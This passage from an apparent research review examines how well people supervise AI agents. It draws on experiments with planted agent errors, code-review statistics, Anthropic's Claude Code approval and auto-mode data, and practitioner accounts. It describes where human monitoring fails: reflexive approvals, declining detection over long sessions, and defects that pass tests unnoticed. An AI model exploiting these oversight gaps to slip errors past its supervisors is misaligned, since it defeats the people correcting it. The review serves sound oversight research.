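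| | Chat | Text in view | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds with the agent per switch | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Spreadsheet points | 79 | 69 | 98 |

With Sidekick, participants left about half as many errors as with chat, a statistically significant difference. They did not do significantly worse at the sums or look at the agent significantly more often or for longer. Their total score was also higher, but that difference fell just short of significance.

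The averages suggest that about half of the planted errors survived with chat and about a quarter with Sidekick. The spreadsheet points imply that about 39 of the 48 cells had an entry at the end of a session in both cases, so the agent had probably planted four to six errors. This estimate ignores mistakes that the agent made without being instructed to.

The text in view did not significantly reduce errors, although participants could read it without leaving their sums. One participant said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Another found it impossible to calculate and read at the same time. Multiple resource theory would predict this, because both tasks involve symbols and focal vision.

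It is hard to tell which part of Sidekick helped. Twenty-one participants said the colours made the agent's state clear, but the window changed colour only after several faulty actions in a row, so two isolated wrong scores may not have triggered the change. The replay, the picture or the pause may have helped more. Stopping the agent automatically seems the most promising part for someone absorbed in diagnosing a fault, because it works even if the supervisor notices nothing, but Chang and colleagues did not test it separately.

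This experiment cannot show how much the sums harmed monitoring, because participants had sums to do in every session. In the sessions without an agent, they filled in the spreadsheet themselves.

A sum is also much easier to leave than a half-finished diagnosis, so participants could check the agent between sums with almost no disruption to their work. They had practised, lost points for errors and seen their scores after every session, so they had more reason than most supervisors to expect the agent to fail.

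### Approving a plan and reviewing the result

Some remedies move the supervisor's work to a time when nothing else is wrong, such as by agreeing on a plan with the agent before it starts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise an agent on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at stepping in once a problematic action was visible.

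This kind of prevention could help someone who is later busy diagnosing a fault, because it does not depend on what they notice during the diagnosis. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single step. In the aquarium question, for example, a plan to look up the prices and compare them would have been sound. Chen and colleagues compared ways of supervising, but did not compare supervisors who had other work with those who had none.

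Another option is to let the agent finish and make its work easier to review afterwards. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, twelve people judged an agent's finished answers using three kinds of summary. When the answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

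The researchers then combined the list with the full record of the agent's actions in a new display, which they tested on twelve new people. Each judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

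The new display saved some time when people caught an error, but two more correct judgements out of 48 are no evidence of better detection. The increase in misplaced confidence is worrying because a busy supervisor who feels sure of a wrong answer has less reason to recheck it after approving it. All these figures are uncertain because only twelve people took part. The researchers also prepared the lists and highlights by hand, and an automatic version might be less accurate.

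Participants in both studies had no other task. They also did not have to decide when to look, because each answer was ready when they arrived.

### What a test of the double task would need

| Study | Other work when the agent failed | Separate fault to diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | None | No |
| Catalan and colleagues | None; no planted failure | No |
| *Coding With "Enemy"* | None reported | None reported |
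| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | Two other jobs for the agent | Possibly, by chance |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, later studies | None | No |
| Chang and colleagues | Two-digit sums | No |
| Chen and colleagues | None reported | None reported |

These studies support the claim that people often miss agents' plausible errors even when they are looking at the work, and that a better display can help people who are also doing an easy task. They don't establish how well people monitor agents while diagnosing another fault.

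The missing experiment would not be difficult to build from the programming tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues used. Every participant would supervise an agent. While doing so, one group would look for the cause of a crash in an unrelated program, with no comment in the code to explain it. A second group would write a new feature of similar difficulty, and a third would have no other work. The agent's work would contain the same silent defects at the same times for all three groups.

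The researchers would also have to decide what the agent may do before anyone approves its work. If it only writes code for later review, participants can finish the diagnosis before checking the code and lose only time. For the experiment to resemble a cockpit, the agent would have to act on something that keeps changing, so that detecting an error late does harm. One example is a simulated online shop that loses money for as long as its prices are wrong.

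Such an experiment could get more than one observation from each person, which would make it cheaper than a flight simulator study. But participants come to expect faults here as well. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had performed, and the share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51%.

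## Reports from people who supervise AI agents at work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Most used coding agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most of the developers never chose to look at an agent's reasoning while it was running, and those who looked mostly skimmed it.

The researchers think this is because the tasks were small. The developers broke large jobs into pieces that the agent finished quickly, and then checked the result. This is a sensible way to avoid having to monitor an agent while doing other work, because the agent has little time to go wrong before it stops, but it doesn't help with an agent that runs for hours.

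Some developers suspected trouble when an agent ran unusually long, which they could notice only if they kept track of the time. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

When the agent had finished, developers used shortcuts. They assumed it had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the changes, or trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. But another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

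A supervisor who is already diagnosing another fault has even more reason to use these shortcuts. Someone relying on tests would have missed every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, because those defects passed the checks. The interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed, since people can't report errors they never noticed.

### A laboratory that tests agents

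Passi and Singh's report *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The scientists run the agents under fixed conditions and examine the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching them continuously.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly's data for all of them instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging these across the group. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer was within the accepted margin, and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the mistake only by reviewing its steps.

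Passi and Singh's example of real-time monitoring is a graph of a walking fly's leg movements. The fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, the lead researcher can see at once that something is wrong. The graph is the laboratory's nearest equivalent to an altimeter, although he was demonstrating a way to check the analysis rather than watching an agent at work.

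A scientist could look straight at the graph and miss some errors. Python numbers list items from zero and MATLAB from one, so if an agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The lines still alternate and the graph still looks plausible.

The scientists also tried to prevent errors by giving the agent instructions before a run, which Passi and Singh call steering. The scientists disagreed about how much of the method to specify. Short instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while detailed ones could give away the solution that the test was meant to elicit. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions but cost more to run with the detailed ones. Writing detailed instructions takes time and thought, but a supervisor can do it before the agent starts and before any other fault needs attention.

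Reading the agents' records took the most attention. Passi and Singh cite a test in which the five agents of a system called Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, while working on a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour just to read them.

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give people dedicated time for oversight instead of adding it to a full workload. This seems sensible, but the fieldwork did not test it. The scientists' job was to evaluate agents, so they probably examined the agents' work more closely than most users would. Passi was also an author of the interview study, so the two accounts are not independent.

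### Approvals and interruptions

Usage records cover many more people than interviews can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Newer users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

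Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every action but step in when something needs correcting. Other explanations are possible. If experienced users' turns were 1.8 times as long, they would interrupt no more often per minute than new users. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

More importantly, the records do not show how many errors users missed. Suppose the agent makes an error in 10% of new users' turns and 30% of experienced users' turns, because experienced users give it harder work. Even if every interruption caught an error, new users would catch half of the errors and experienced users less than a third. Many interruptions had other causes, though. Anthropic attributed 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users having enough help to continue alone.

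A supervisor can become absorbed in another fault only if the agent's turn lasts long enough. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Someone who starts 100 turns a day would have a turn that long about once every ten working days.

Users who keep approval requests switched on rarely refuse them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex, but the 97% figure alone is weak evidence of this, since a careful person would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless.

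A controlled test that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and their detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline could come from a vigilance decrement or from habit, as when pilots stop paying attention to a chime they hear on every flight. It is not evidence that the testers were absorbed in another fault.

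Anthropic reported these results to promote auto mode, in which an automated check decides which actions to block. The check stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, so independent replication would be valuable. Automatic blocking should help supervisors who are busy with a diagnosis, as Sidekick's automatic stop might. It could also lead them to check less, as Parasuraman's participants did when automation was consistently reliable. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

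### Reviewing twice as much code

Reviewers can also be overwhelmed after agents have finished. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the shared version.

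| | Earlier level | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. Based on this growth and the shares in the table, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review. The number with a written comment also rose by about two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more work in total, but it covered a smaller share of the code.

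This does not show that reviewers were inattentive. Late in the study, the company deliberately began sending pull requests through automated review and approval. Some reviewers may have read a change carefully and approved it without comment. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored changes were no less likely than the others to get a human review.

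The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because the review that decided what to merge had also changed. A rise in *reverts*, changes that undo earlier ones, would be a better sign of trouble, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly.

Flat or falling revert rates are weak evidence that review has not got worse, because somebody has to notice a defect before reverting it. Suppose 4% of merged changes contain a serious defect, and developers notice and revert half of these. The revert rate is 2%. If review gets worse, so that 8% contain a defect but developers notice and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed defect has risen from 2% to 6%.

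Growth in output can also make the revert rate look lower than it is. If developers take a month to revert a bad change and output grows by 10% a month, the measured rate is last month's mistakes divided by this month's larger output, so a true rate of 2% appears as 1.8%.

Developers can also repair a defect without reverting the change. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 AI use had raised bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They also checked whether developers returned to fix their own AI-written changes within two weeks, and found no disproportionate increase in fixes. But this check would miss defects that a colleague fixed or that nobody found within two weeks. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and accept that their measures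 miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers other software projects, at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes made without AI, and the review rate for changes made with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the difference, which suggests that people who submitted many changes accounted for most of it.

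*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Yet *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Both findings could be true if a few large projects account for most of the unreviewed changes.

Projects that skipped reviews did so selectively, merging 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This pattern seems to fit Moray's argument for checking low-risk work less often better than it fits a general lapse of attention.

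### Losing track of several agents

In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani says he can supervise at most three or four agents at once, depending on how complex the work is. He writes that part of his mind stays occupied with what an agent he has not checked for twenty minutes might be getting wrong. When he loses track of how far he can trust an agent's work, he has to reread everything it has produced. He also warns that by noon people may be accepting whatever the agents produce, while feeling productive.

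Osmani's account is testimony, and he describes no particular error that he missed. Like pilots' voluntary reports, such accounts cannot show how common the problem is. His ceiling is also his own estimate, and he did not test it by counting errors with different numbers of agents.

Osmani writes that people have reached their limit for a session when they start to lose confidence in the work they are accepting. That signal may come too late, because participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were usually confident even when they had missed a defect. Osmani recommends giving each agent a narrower task before trying fewer agents. He also sets a fixed length for each session, which could help an absorbed supervisor if an alarm or something similar announces the end, so that the supervisor does not have to remember to check the time.

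Even a carefully planned session may leave little time for an unexpected fault. Osmani gives the example of a two-hour session with three agents, each producing work that he can review in 30 minutes. If he reviews all of it during the session, 30 minutes remain for everything else, and the 25-minute diagnosis in the earlier fan-out example would use nearly all of that time.

### Records of the double task

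The interviews, the laboratory fieldwork and Osmani's essay contain no specific case in which someone missed an agent's error while diagnosing a separate fault. Anthropic's post on auto mode describes three incidents inside the company, but they don't provide such a case either. The automated check blocked the actions, so there was no detection delay to measure, and Anthropic does not say what the responsible staff were doing.

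An incident in which an agent's error went unnoticed for hours would not be enough either, because the cause of the delay cannot be inferred from its length alone, as with the stuck valve. A useful report would give the time of the error, the time someone noticed it, and what that person was doing in between. The voice and flight recorders on Eastern 401 provided these details for much of the crew's work on the light.

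Usage records could supply some of this information, because Anthropic can link a user's requests across sessions in Claude Code. Researchers could look for people who are debugging a program in one session while an agent works on something unrelated in another. They could compare how long these people take to correct the agent with how long they take when they are writing new code. Researchers would have to identify the agent's errors independently, because counting only the errors users corrected would leave out the ones they missed.
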